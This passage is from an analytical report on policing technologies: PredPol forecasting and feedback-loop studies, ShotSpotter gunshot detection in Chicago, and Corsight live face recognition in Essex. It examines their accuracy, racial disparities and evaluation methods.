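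HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that the Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and so was very similar to the data in PredPol's systems. This seems like a weak answer, because drug possession records are mostly of incidents that police discovered themselves, whether or not they made an arrest, and in the urn model, leaving out discovered incidents stops the feedback loop.

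For burglary, the feedback loop may work in the opposite direction. If patrols deter burglars, a patrolled box produces fewer reports, its score falls and the officers move on. Jabri found about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes with PredPol patrols, but also signs of more recorded traffic incidents. The direction of the loop therefore depends on which crimes a department feeds into the software.

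Arrests may not add much fuel either. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots produced only 4 arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in long-standing ones. (A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of any reduction.)

The Markup (2021), an American news outlet that investigates technology, obtained real PredPol forecasts for 38 jurisdictions, which Lum and Isaac did not have. The forecasts disproportionately sent officers to poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents, although the outlet reported PredPol's argument that leaving race out of the data "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other methods. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, according to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*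 (2021), the recommended neighbourhoods had three times the city's average Latino population and twice its low-income population.

Those neighbourhoods may also have had more burglaries, in which case the forecasts could have been right. Even then, their innocent residents would have been more exposed to police, with or without a feedback loop.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The best field evidence on arrests comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm being tested. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day's map was chosen at random from two versions, one made by the algorithm and one by a police analyst, and the officers did not know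 which kind they had. The comparison covered 249 days with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

The crimes studied were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts'. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but Brantingham and colleagues say their estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's evidence site, overstates the result by presenting the 7.4 per cent as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' maps.

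On arrests, the racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests across each division were also about the same, perhaps slightly lower in Southwest on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, though, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm picking places with more crime, and compare arrests with recorded crimes in the boxes:

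| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. I'd be a bit careful with this adjustment, since the crime count includes every type of crime the department records. When an officer finds drugs on someone and arrests them, that can add one to both the arrest count and the crime count, so a rise in such arrests might barely change the ratio.

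Random assignment makes this a good test of whether replacing an analyst with the algorithm changes who gets arrested, but it could not detect a bias that both share. If Black and Latino people made up 80 per cent of arrests under either map but committed 60 per cent of the offences, the experiment would show no difference between the maps. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves are biased, though they also conclude that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" under the conditions they tested.

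The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Officers used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' on others, and crimes reported on both kinds of day went into the same files. Any distortion that built up over the months would have affected the algorithm's maps and probably the analysts' as well.

Arrests are also a small part of what police do to people. The department has about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and 1.6 per cent of these are arrests. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches. They reasonably think it improbable that these rose while arrests stayed level, but the study does not count residents whom officers stopped and released.

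Jabri compared patrolled boxes with boxes of similar predicted risk that police were not told to patrol. The comparison was possible because, in November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its daytime forecasts, and PredPol kept computing the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers. The patrols widened the gap between Black and white arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because arrests of white people fell. They also widened the gap in traffic arrests, where the evidence suggests that more Black people were arrested.

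The two results are compatible. Patrols directed by an algorithm and patrols directed by an analyst may lead to the same racial pattern of arrests, even if patrolling the predicted areas affects Black and white people differently.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

The vendors' defence depends on victims' reports being a fair guide to crime. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, using a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá said whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime from 13 to 33 per cent.

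| District | Victims of crime | Share who reported it | Residents with a reported crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Usaquén had more victims per head, but Kennedy would look more dangerous in police files.

To test how this affects forecasts, Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched the survey. They trained one model like PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each model picked 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The model trained on all crimes did well in every district. The model trained on reported crimes picked 20 per cent of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy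 before the model flagged it. A much simpler method, which averages past crime in each square, had the same problem.

This simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback. Its crimes were invented to suit the model, which should have made the task easier. Unequal reporting alone was still enough to send police to the wrong places, and the error would mainly have harmed people in Usaquén by giving them too little protection.

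Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true number, but the model often still placed them in the wrong squares within a district. Fixing this would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas, which no city is likely to pay for. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) instead proposes a way to fit the model when many crimes are missing from the data, and tests it on a similar simulation.

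The direction of the error will differ from city to city. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults when victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations. If that pattern held across whole neighbourhoods, police relying on a forecast based on victims' reports would send too many patrols to Black areas relative to the assaults committed there.

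### Checking real forecasts in Plainfield

Once police act on a forecast, it is hard to tell whether it was accurate. If officers go to a predicted location and no crime happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the officers may have deterred someone. Plainfield, New Jersey, largely avoided this problem because its police bought the software but hardly used it. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by The Markup, examined the forecasts for February to December 2018. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

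In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup compared 23,631 predictions with crime reports, after excluding locations that officers had visited. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a per cent, matched a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions were correct, so an officer would have had to visit about 180 predicted locations for each correct one.

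The success rate in these figures could not have been high, because the software made 80 predictions a day while police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, a little over one a day. Even if every crime had fallen in its own correctly predicted box, only about 1.4 per cent of the predictions would have been right, though overlapping boxes could raise that somewhat. Making fewer predictions would probably have improved the success rate without making the model any better.

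The software anticipated 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 per cent, and this share is more informative about the model. The Markup describes the software's performance as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A fairer comparison would be with a local officer who has a list of last month's burglaries. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

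The Plainfield check still compared the forecasts with police records, so it missed any crime that nobody reported. It also can't show whether following the forecasts would have distorted the records, because nobody followed them.

### Comparing systems in Baltimore

Many police departments that give up predictive software would go back to mapping hot spots. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with hot-spot maps that add up past crimes in each area without giving recent ones more weight. It tested maps based on a month of records and maps based on a year.

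Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days using Baltimore's real crime records, starting in January 2019. Each day, the method assigned officers to neighbourhoods, the officers detected some of that day's crimes, and the simulation added those crimes to the records for the next day. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime, two had a 75 per cent chance, and so on. The researchers ran eight versions, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

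| Result over 300 days | Versions out of eight |
|---|---|
| PredPol's method detected the most crime | 7 |
| It had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 |
| Its patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time | 8 |
| Patrols from one-month maps became more unequal | 6 |
| Patrols from one-year maps became more unequal | 3 |

PredPol's method was usually fairer and more accurate than the older maps on average, but it drifted more often. By the final day, the one-year maps detected the most crime in six of the eight versions. Evaluators who stopped after a month could easily recommend the wrong system.

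Surprisingly, PredPol's method shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most versions when it used all crimes. Oakland's result therefore does not necessarily hold for another city or another set of crimes.

I would not read too much into the fairness scores. The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so a system scores well for matching patrols to records that earlier patrols helped to produce. It also assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, which was the mistake in Bogotá, and it leaves out deterrence. It has a lone officer detect half of all crimes in a neighbourhood, which is implausibly high and probably makes the feedback stronger than it would be in reality. The comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute numbers.

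### Where the tools stand in 2026

Some researchers have turned from forecasting crime to checking crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime patterns and identifies any whose reporting differs from the rest of the group. Auditors can use these differences to decide where to look, but not to calculate how many crimes are missing from the records. If every area in a group under-reports to the same degree, the method will presumably not detect it.

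PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, no longer operates. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023 and move its customers to Resource Router, a patrol-management product from SoundThinking. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, has an older business running a network of microphones used to send police to the sound of gunfire, and it acquired HunchLab in 2018. It hired Geolitica's engineers and said that it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but that it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

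## Gunshot sensors in Chicago

SoundThinking's microphone network, ShotSpotter, can direct officers to shootings that nobody reports, while forecasting software depends on crimes already recorded. Chicago became the company's largest customer in 2018. The city paid about $9 million a year until September 2024, when Mayor Brandon Johnson's administration ended the service.

### From a bang to a patrol car

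When several microphones pick up a loud bang, software checks whether it sounds like a gunshot and works out its location from the direction of the sound and small differences in when it reached each microphone. A ShotSpotter employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound, ideally within a minute of the shot. This review takes some judgement. An Associated Press story carried by NCJA, a US criminal justice association, describes a confidential company guide with instructions to check, among other things, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company says human review makes the alerts more accurate.

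A Chicago police analyst passed each alert to the city's emergency dispatchers, who sent officers at Priority 1, the same rank as 911 calls about an immediate threat to life. The officers had to search within 25 metres of the reported spot for victims, witnesses and evidence.

The city that buys the system chooses the area it covers, according to *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank. Chicago chose 12 of its 22 police districts, on the South and West Sides, and started with those that had the most gun violence.

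### What the 97 per cent counts

The company advertised an accuracy of 97 per cent and paid a consulting firm to check it. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts sent to customers between 2019 and 2021 and reports an accuracy of 97.69 per cent. The errors it counts include false alerts, gunfire that the system missed or reviewers dismissed, and locations that were off by more than 25 metres.

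The auditors counted an error only if a police department reported it and ShotSpotter's own staff then agreed. If the department reported no error, they counted the alert as correct. They did not compare the alerts with any independent record of gunfire.

Police often have nothing to report, because officers who arrive at an empty street can't tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or set off a firework. They are in an even worse position to report missed shots. The audit itself cites an estimate that 88 per cent of gunfire goes unreported to police, and a department can't complain about a missed shot that it never heard of. (The estimate is also somewhat circular. It comes from ShotSpotter data, so any fireworks among the alerts would make the public look worse at reporting gunfire than it is.)

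Edgeworth tested whether departments that report few errors inflated the result. Removing the departments that reported the fewest lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this test is reassuring only if the remaining departments report most of their errors. Suppose 5 per cent of alerts are false everywhere and every department reports a tenth of them. The audit would find a false alert rate of 0.5 per cent, and removing the departments with the fewest reports would barely change it. The rate Edgeworth found was 0.36 per cent. The company calls this a false positive rate, but it is a share of alerts, so it relates to precision. Calculating a false positive rate would require a count of all the fireworks and backfires that the system correctly ignored.

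Live-fire tests, in which police fire guns at known times and places, are the closest thing to a clean benchmark for gunshot sensors. VerBruggen lists detection rates of 70 per cent in St. Louis, 81 per cent in Redwood City, 90 per cent in Las Vegas and over 99 per cent in Charleston. These are true positive rates, so a city can't tell from them how many of its alerts will be fireworks.

### What the 9 per cent counts

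The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined what officers found when they responded to the sensors' alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding those alerts raises the share to 10.9 per cent. If all of them had led to evidence, the share would be 26 per cent.

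The two headline figures treat the same alert very differently:

| What happened after the alert | In the 97% | In the 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Officers found evidence of a gun crime at the reported spot | Correct | Evidence |
| Officers found nothing, and police reported no error | Correct | No evidence |
| Police recorded no outcome and reported no error | Correct | No evidence |
| Police reported a false alert, and the company agreed | Error | No evidence |

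If Chicago reported false alerts at the average rate for all customers, it reported about 180 in this period. Some 45,000 alerts, around 90 per cent of the total, would then have neither evidence of a gun crime nor an accepted report of a false alarm. The share of alerts that were gunfire could therefore be anywhere from about 9 to over 99 per cent.

Someone may have fired a gun even when police find no evidence of it, because revolvers keep their casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and officers searching in the dark will miss some. Two other cities counted false alerts separately from inconclusive ones. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, 1,614 alerts produced distinct evidence of gunfire, 40 were confirmed false, and 1,995 were inconclusive. In New York in June 2023, police confirmed 122 shootings, called 47 alerts unfounded and left 771 unconfirmed. Among alerts that police could settle,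 98 per cent were real in Winston-Salem and 72 per cent in New York. Because of the selective labels problem, both figures are probably too high for alerts in general. A gunshot often leaves a casing, while a firework may leave nothing that rules out a gun.

The company and the Inspector General agree that the Chicago report assessed the use of ShotSpotter rather than its technical accuracy. In the press release *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence*, Deputy Inspector General Deborah Witzburg said that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* calls it an audit of how police used the tool, and adds that the data were incomplete. For a commander deciding whether to send a car, the 9 per cent is the more useful number, since it means that about one trip in eleven results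 in recorded evidence.

Whether anyone also called 911 makes a large difference to what officers find. VerBruggen gives Chicago police figures for January to September 2024, from which these approximate counts follow:

| | Alerts with a 911 call | Alerts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Cases in which officers aided a gunshot victim | 152 | 8 |
| Guns recovered | 400 | 100 |
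| Arrests | 400 | 100 |
| Shell casings recovered | 27,000 | 6,000 |

The 6,000 casings are good evidence that many of the alerts without a call were real gunfire. But police made about 250 trips to such alerts for each gun they recovered, and about 3,000 for each victim they aided.

### Sensors, race and police stops

In 2024 the magazine *Wired* obtained the leaked locations of more than 25,000 ShotSpotter sensors across many cities. It found that nearly 70 per cent of people living in a neighbourhood with a sensor were Black or Latino. VerBruggen compared maps of the sensors and shootings in Chicago, New York and Miami and found a close match. Black Americans die in gun homicides at 13 times the rate of white Americans, so a city that placed sensors based only on shootings would still put most of them in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

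That is a reasonable defence of the placement, and these neighbourhoods would also gain most if the system worked. But an assessment of harm should still include residents' exposure to the system. Police in Chicago made about 88 trips a day that produced no recorded evidence of a gun crime, almost all in the covered districts. The microphones also add gunfire to police records only where the city has installed them, much as patrols add drug offences only where they go.

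Some officers then used those files to help justify stopping people on the street. The Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to at least one police stop. A keyword search of officers' written reports turned up another 1,366 stops. In many of those that the office sampled, officers gave the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down, without linking the stop to a particular alert. The records are too poor to show how often this happened. Better microphones would not fix the problem, because even a perfectly accurate alert from last week is very weak evidence against a man walking down the same street today.

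Eric Piza, a criminologist who led several studies of the system, found similar racial disparities in police enforcement after alerts and after 911 calls. This suggests that the alerts did not make officers more likely to single people out by race once they arrived. But the comparison would probably miss stops that followed no particular alert. More Black residents would also be stopped if police made more visits, even if the disparity stayed the same.

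### Slower responses to other emergencies

An officer searching for casings can't answer another call. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how this affected 911 response times in Chicago, using data from 2016 to 2022. The 12 districts with sensors got them at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, and the other ten never did. The researchers compared the change in response times after a district's sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without sensors. The method assumes that response times would otherwise have followed similar trends, and the trends showed little sign of diverging before the sensors went live.

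| Priority 1 calls | Average | Change with ShotSpotter |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher sends an officer | About 5 minutes | 22% longer, about 1 minute |
| Time until an officer arrives | About 13 minutes | 13% longer, nearly 2 minutes |
| Calls that end in an arrest | 3% | 9% fewer |

The percentages apply to calls unrelated to gunfire. The fall in arrests is small in absolute terms, since police made roughly 27 arrests per 1,000 calls where they would have made 30. The delays may matter more for medical calls, because ambulance crews wait for police when a scene may be dangerous. Topper and Ferrazares found that police took 69 seconds longer to reach medical calls.

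VerBruggen doubts that the alerts take enough officer time to explain the delays. Topper and Ferrazares put the work at about 70 dispatches and 75 officer-hours a day, which is only 12 minutes a month for each officer on the force. However, that average includes officers who were off duty or in other districts. The pattern of delays is consistent with a shortage of available officers. The estimated delay in arrival was close to zero on the day shift, when alerts were rare, and nearly three minutes on the afternoon and evening shift. Dispatch times rose by 27 per cent on days with fewer officers than usual and by 14 per cent on days with more.

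Each additional alert in a district was also associated with a six-second rise in that day's average dispatch time. Covered districts averaged six alerts a day, which corresponds to 36 seconds, a little over half of the estimated delay. So the alerts probably explain much of the slowdown, but perhaps not all of it. Police also opened data centres in many of the same districts at around the same time, though adjusting for them changed the results little. The dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures because officers failed to log their arrival on about 45 per cent of calls.

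### Faster arrival at shootings, and perhaps fewer deaths

The same gap in the logs affects the main evidence for ShotSpotter's benefits. According to a police report obtained by South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, officers responded more than two minutes faster to alerts than to 911 calls between 2018 and April 2024. The report used arrival times that officers logged themselves. Researchers at Northeastern University used GPS data from patrol cars and found a difference of only about ten seconds for shots-fired calls and nonfatal shootings.

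*Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* compared districts with the sensors to a weighted mix of similar areas. Police recovered more guns in the districts with sensors, but fatal and nonfatal shootings did not change. Based on this research, Piza wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that cancelling the contract made sense.

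Chau, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, think that cities should not wait for statistically significant results. They studied over 41,000 shooting victims and compared those on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Victims on the covered side were less likely to die, a difference equivalent to 49 fewer deaths a year, according to *Study*, an article by Hecke (2026) for the local news site CWB Chicago. The difference could be due to chance, and ruling that out by the usual standard would take about 87 years of Chicago data. But the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so saving one life a year would more than pay for the contract. Chau and colleagues estimate a 70 to 99.6 per cent chance that the benefits exceeded the costs, though the top figure assumes that ShotSpotter caused no additional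 shootings.

An estimate of 49 lives saved a year looks too high. At the 2024 rate, Chicago officers aided about 220 gunshot victims a year after alerts, so more than one in five of them would have had to survive because of the sensors. One of Piza's studies, with data up to 2019, estimated the effect at between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings per covered district, or at most about ten fewer deaths in total. The argument about cost requires far fewer than 49 lives saved, though, and neither check rules out one or two a year. Nobody has measured whether slower responses to other emergencies led to as many deaths as the system prevented.

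### After the shutdown

Chicago switched the sensors off on 22 September 2024, which let researchers test whether the effects reversed. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, published in May 2026, reports that responses to Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunfire became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. Johnson cited the analysis as proof that his policies worked.

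City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) notes that this compares spring and summer with autumn and winter, when Chicago gets fewer urgent calls. The project's other comparison, between the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025, avoids that problem. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster where there had been sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. The difference of about a minute and a quarter is a much better estimate than 4.2 minutes, and it is fairly close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived. It is still weak evidence by itself, and SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* rightly criticizes the project for publishing no statistical tests.

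Homicides fell by 32 per cent between the same two nine-month periods in the areas that lost sensors, although supporters had warned that violence would rise. Murder was also falling sharply across the country. The shutdown evidently did not cause a large surge in homicides, but these numbers are too coarse to rule out a few additional deaths. By October 2025, CWB Chicago had counted 55 incidents in which people were found shot in formerly covered areas when nobody had reported the gunfire or callers had given a poor location. It is unclear how many of those victims would have fared better with an alert.

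Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported the return of gunshot detection technology in a November 2026 referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city was already preparing a pilot of possible replacements for ShotSpotter. On 18 November, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Joanie Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

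## Live face recognition in Essex and London

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police want to find. Unlike gunshot sensors, the cameras direct officers to a particular person rather than a place. Police in England and Wales often run the cameras from marked vans. Thirteen forces were using them by the end of 2025, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, and in January 2026 the home secretary said the number of vans would rise from 10 to 50.

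In Essex, a county east of London, two tests of the same company's software at the same setting gave very different results. In London, the dispute is mainly about who walks past the cameras.

### Watchlists, thresholds and false alerts

The photographs make up a watchlist, and Essex Police compile a new one for each deployment. *Equality impact assessment*, by Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, reports that the lists average about 2,000 images. A list can include people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose bail conditions forbid them to be in the area, and missing people.

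The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures, and officers nearby decide whether to approach the person. Essex has used a threshold of 55, on a scale of 1 to 100, in every deployment. That threshold is meaningful only for this software. In an earlier assessment, Essex promised a threshold of at least 0.6, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from tests of NEC's NeoFace, a rival product that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses.

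Testers measure the true positive rate among people on the watchlist and the false positive rate among everyone else, counting each walk past the cameras as one case. The false positive rate depends on the length of the list, because the software compares every passer-by with every photograph. If two different people match with probability q and the list has N photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

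1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ N × q

as long as the result is small. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts.

National police guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000. Very few passers-by are on a watchlist, so a system can meet that limit even if most of its alerts are wrong. In its first 76 deployments, Essex scanned an average of 34,000 faces and got between four and five correct alerts per deployment. A system that only just met the limit would also produce about 34 false alerts each time, so about seven in every eight alerts would be wrong.

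### Three tests of Corsight's software

Essex buys its face-matching software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Its scores fell as the tests got closer to an Essex street:

| Test | Conditions | People on the list identified |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security, 2022 | Technology trial designed to imitate heavy foot traffic | 99.8% |
| National Physical Laboratory, published 2026 | Footage recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022 | 89% |
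| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Live police deployment in Chelmsford, Essex | 50.7% |

The American figure comes from information that Corsight gave the force. Corsight also supplied figures from the US standards institute NIST, and said they showed that its software had the smallest differences in error between groups of any tested. But NIST held no information to support the figures, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

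The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested Corsight's software in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It reused video that the Met had collected to test NEC's software. In the summer of 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets had mingled with the crowds at five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Each walked past the cameras about ten times. To measure correct identifications, the laboratory compared the video with the participants' photographs, mixed in with about 180,000 police custody images. To measure false alerts, it removed the participants' photographs, so any match had to be wrong.

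At threshold 55, the software identified participants on 89.3 per cent of their walks and raised seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, a rate of about 0.17 per cent. The laboratory divided this rate by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000 photographs, which is the published figure of 0.017 per cent, or 1 in 5,700. For a list of 1,800 photographs, close to the length of an Essex list, it estimated a rate of about 1 in 57,000.

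Cambridge researchers ran their test in February 2025 with 188 actors, who walked past a police van during a real deployment. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist.

The threshold can't explain the gap, since both figures are for a threshold of 55. The length of the watchlist can't explain it either, since the laboratory reports that the true positive rate hardly changes with length. The laboratory's list was also about ninety times as long as a typical Essex one, which if anything should have made the task harder. The software version might explain some of the gap. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, but Jennings gives no version number for the Cambridge test.

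The conditions probably explain more of the 39-point gap. The laboratory's video came from bright summer days, and the organisers asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached. Staff photographed them the same day to police standards, without glasses. Even then, the true positive rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. A van in Chelmsford in February had different cameras, a different crowd and probably worse light. No one has tested these factors separately, so their shares of the gap are unknown. An independent committee that advises Essex Police suggested bringing the two research teams together to find an explanation, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

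A commander in Essex should plan on a rate closer to 50% than to 90%. Photographs of wanted people may also be several years old, which would make those people harder to recognise than the laboratory's participants.

### Which people the software recognised, and which it mistook

In Chelmsford the software identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the difference between Black and white participants at about ten percentage points. Earlier research had mostly found the reverse. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that an offender passing the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black.

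This doesn't put innocent people at risk, and arguably no wanted person has a right to go undetected. But if two people are wanted for the same offence and pass the same van, their chances of arrest should not depend on their race.

The force said the laboratory had found no statistically significant bias, which makes the two tests sound more opposed than they are. The laboratory also found that the software correctly identified Black men most often, at 94 per cent, and white men least often, at 86 per cent. For all Black and all white participants, the rates were 90.8 and 87.6 per cent. That difference of about three points has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the true difference could be zero or as large as seven points. Some of the difference may come from the weather or the street, because more Black participants attended on the day when the software did best.

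False alerts are more serious for the public, and here the laboratory's finding of no significant difference at threshold 55 rests on very little data. The seven false alerts came from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that the woman set off about five of the seven. At lower thresholds there were more false alerts to compare:

| False positive rate, list of 180,000 | Threshold 40 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
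|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.2% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Black men | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| White women | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The differences were statistically significant at 50 and below, so they probably still exist at 55 but with too few errors to measure them.

The laboratory called the software equitable if any significant difference between groups would be inconsequential for the people affected, using the limit of 1 in 1,000 as a guide. At threshold 50, the software passed with a watchlist of 1,800 because the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 3,700, but failed with a watchlist of 18,000 because their rate rose to 1 in 375. A police force could therefore make the software fail this test just by lengthening its watchlist.

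The Cambridge researchers recorded six false matches, four of which involved Black participants. Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8 per cent, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If each false match were an independent draw from those observations, four or more of the six would involve Black participants about 3 per cent of the time. But participants walked past the cameras repeatedly, and one person who resembled someone on the watchlist could account for several matches, as happened in the laboratory's test. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right. Jennings reports no disparity in false identifications at threshold 55. Both accounts could be correct if some of the six matches occurred at lower thresholds.

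### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. The public learned why only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published an audit of the force. The force publicly attributed the pause to the potential bias that Cambridge had found. Jennings's assessment gives another reason, that the cameras had produced three false alerts in nine days.

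Only one false alert had occurred before that, in October 2024, when someone loaded a thumbnail version of a photograph. Essex Police state on their website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts, but Jennings's own descriptions don't fit that very well. One of the August photographs was tiny, but he calls another "of reasonable quality", and the person stopped closely resembled it. The last alert involved a large image of a missing child, taken from the side, and the score was 75. No threshold under discussion would have prevented that alert, since the highest score for a false match in the laboratory's test was 61.

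The website also gives the number of faces scanned as more than 108,000, while the impact assessment gives 2,586,230. The website puts the risk of a false alert at less than 0.2 per cent, or fewer than one in 57,000 faces, although 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The percentage appears to come from the laboratory's run with 180,000 photographs, and the ratio from its estimate for 1,800 photographs.

During the pause, Corsight changed the software to reduce the disparity in correct identifications. The force also raised the minimum face size it would accept in both watchlist and camera images. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* explains why the force kept the threshold at 55 although Cambridge had suggested lowering it. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had told the force that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7 per cent more people but raise the proportion of false alarms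 by 0.23 per cent, which might not be worth it.

The increase in false alarms must come from the run with 180,000 photographs. With a list of 2,000, the increase would be about ninety times smaller, or one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. Taylor's advice may still be sound. By the time of Jennings's assessment, the force had recorded 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones. If both counts had changed in the same proportions as in the laboratory, a threshold of 51 would have produced about seven more correct alerts and five more false ones. The gain could be larger on a street like the one in Chelmsford, where the software missed half the people it should have found.

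The force resumed deployments in 2026. In the first 22, it made 353,000 attempted matches and received 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*. That is one alert for about every 2,000 faces, compared with one in 7,300 before the pause. Better software, better-chosen watchlists or a different way of counting faces could have caused the rise. Corsight has changed the software, so the results of the two tests may not apply to the version now in use.

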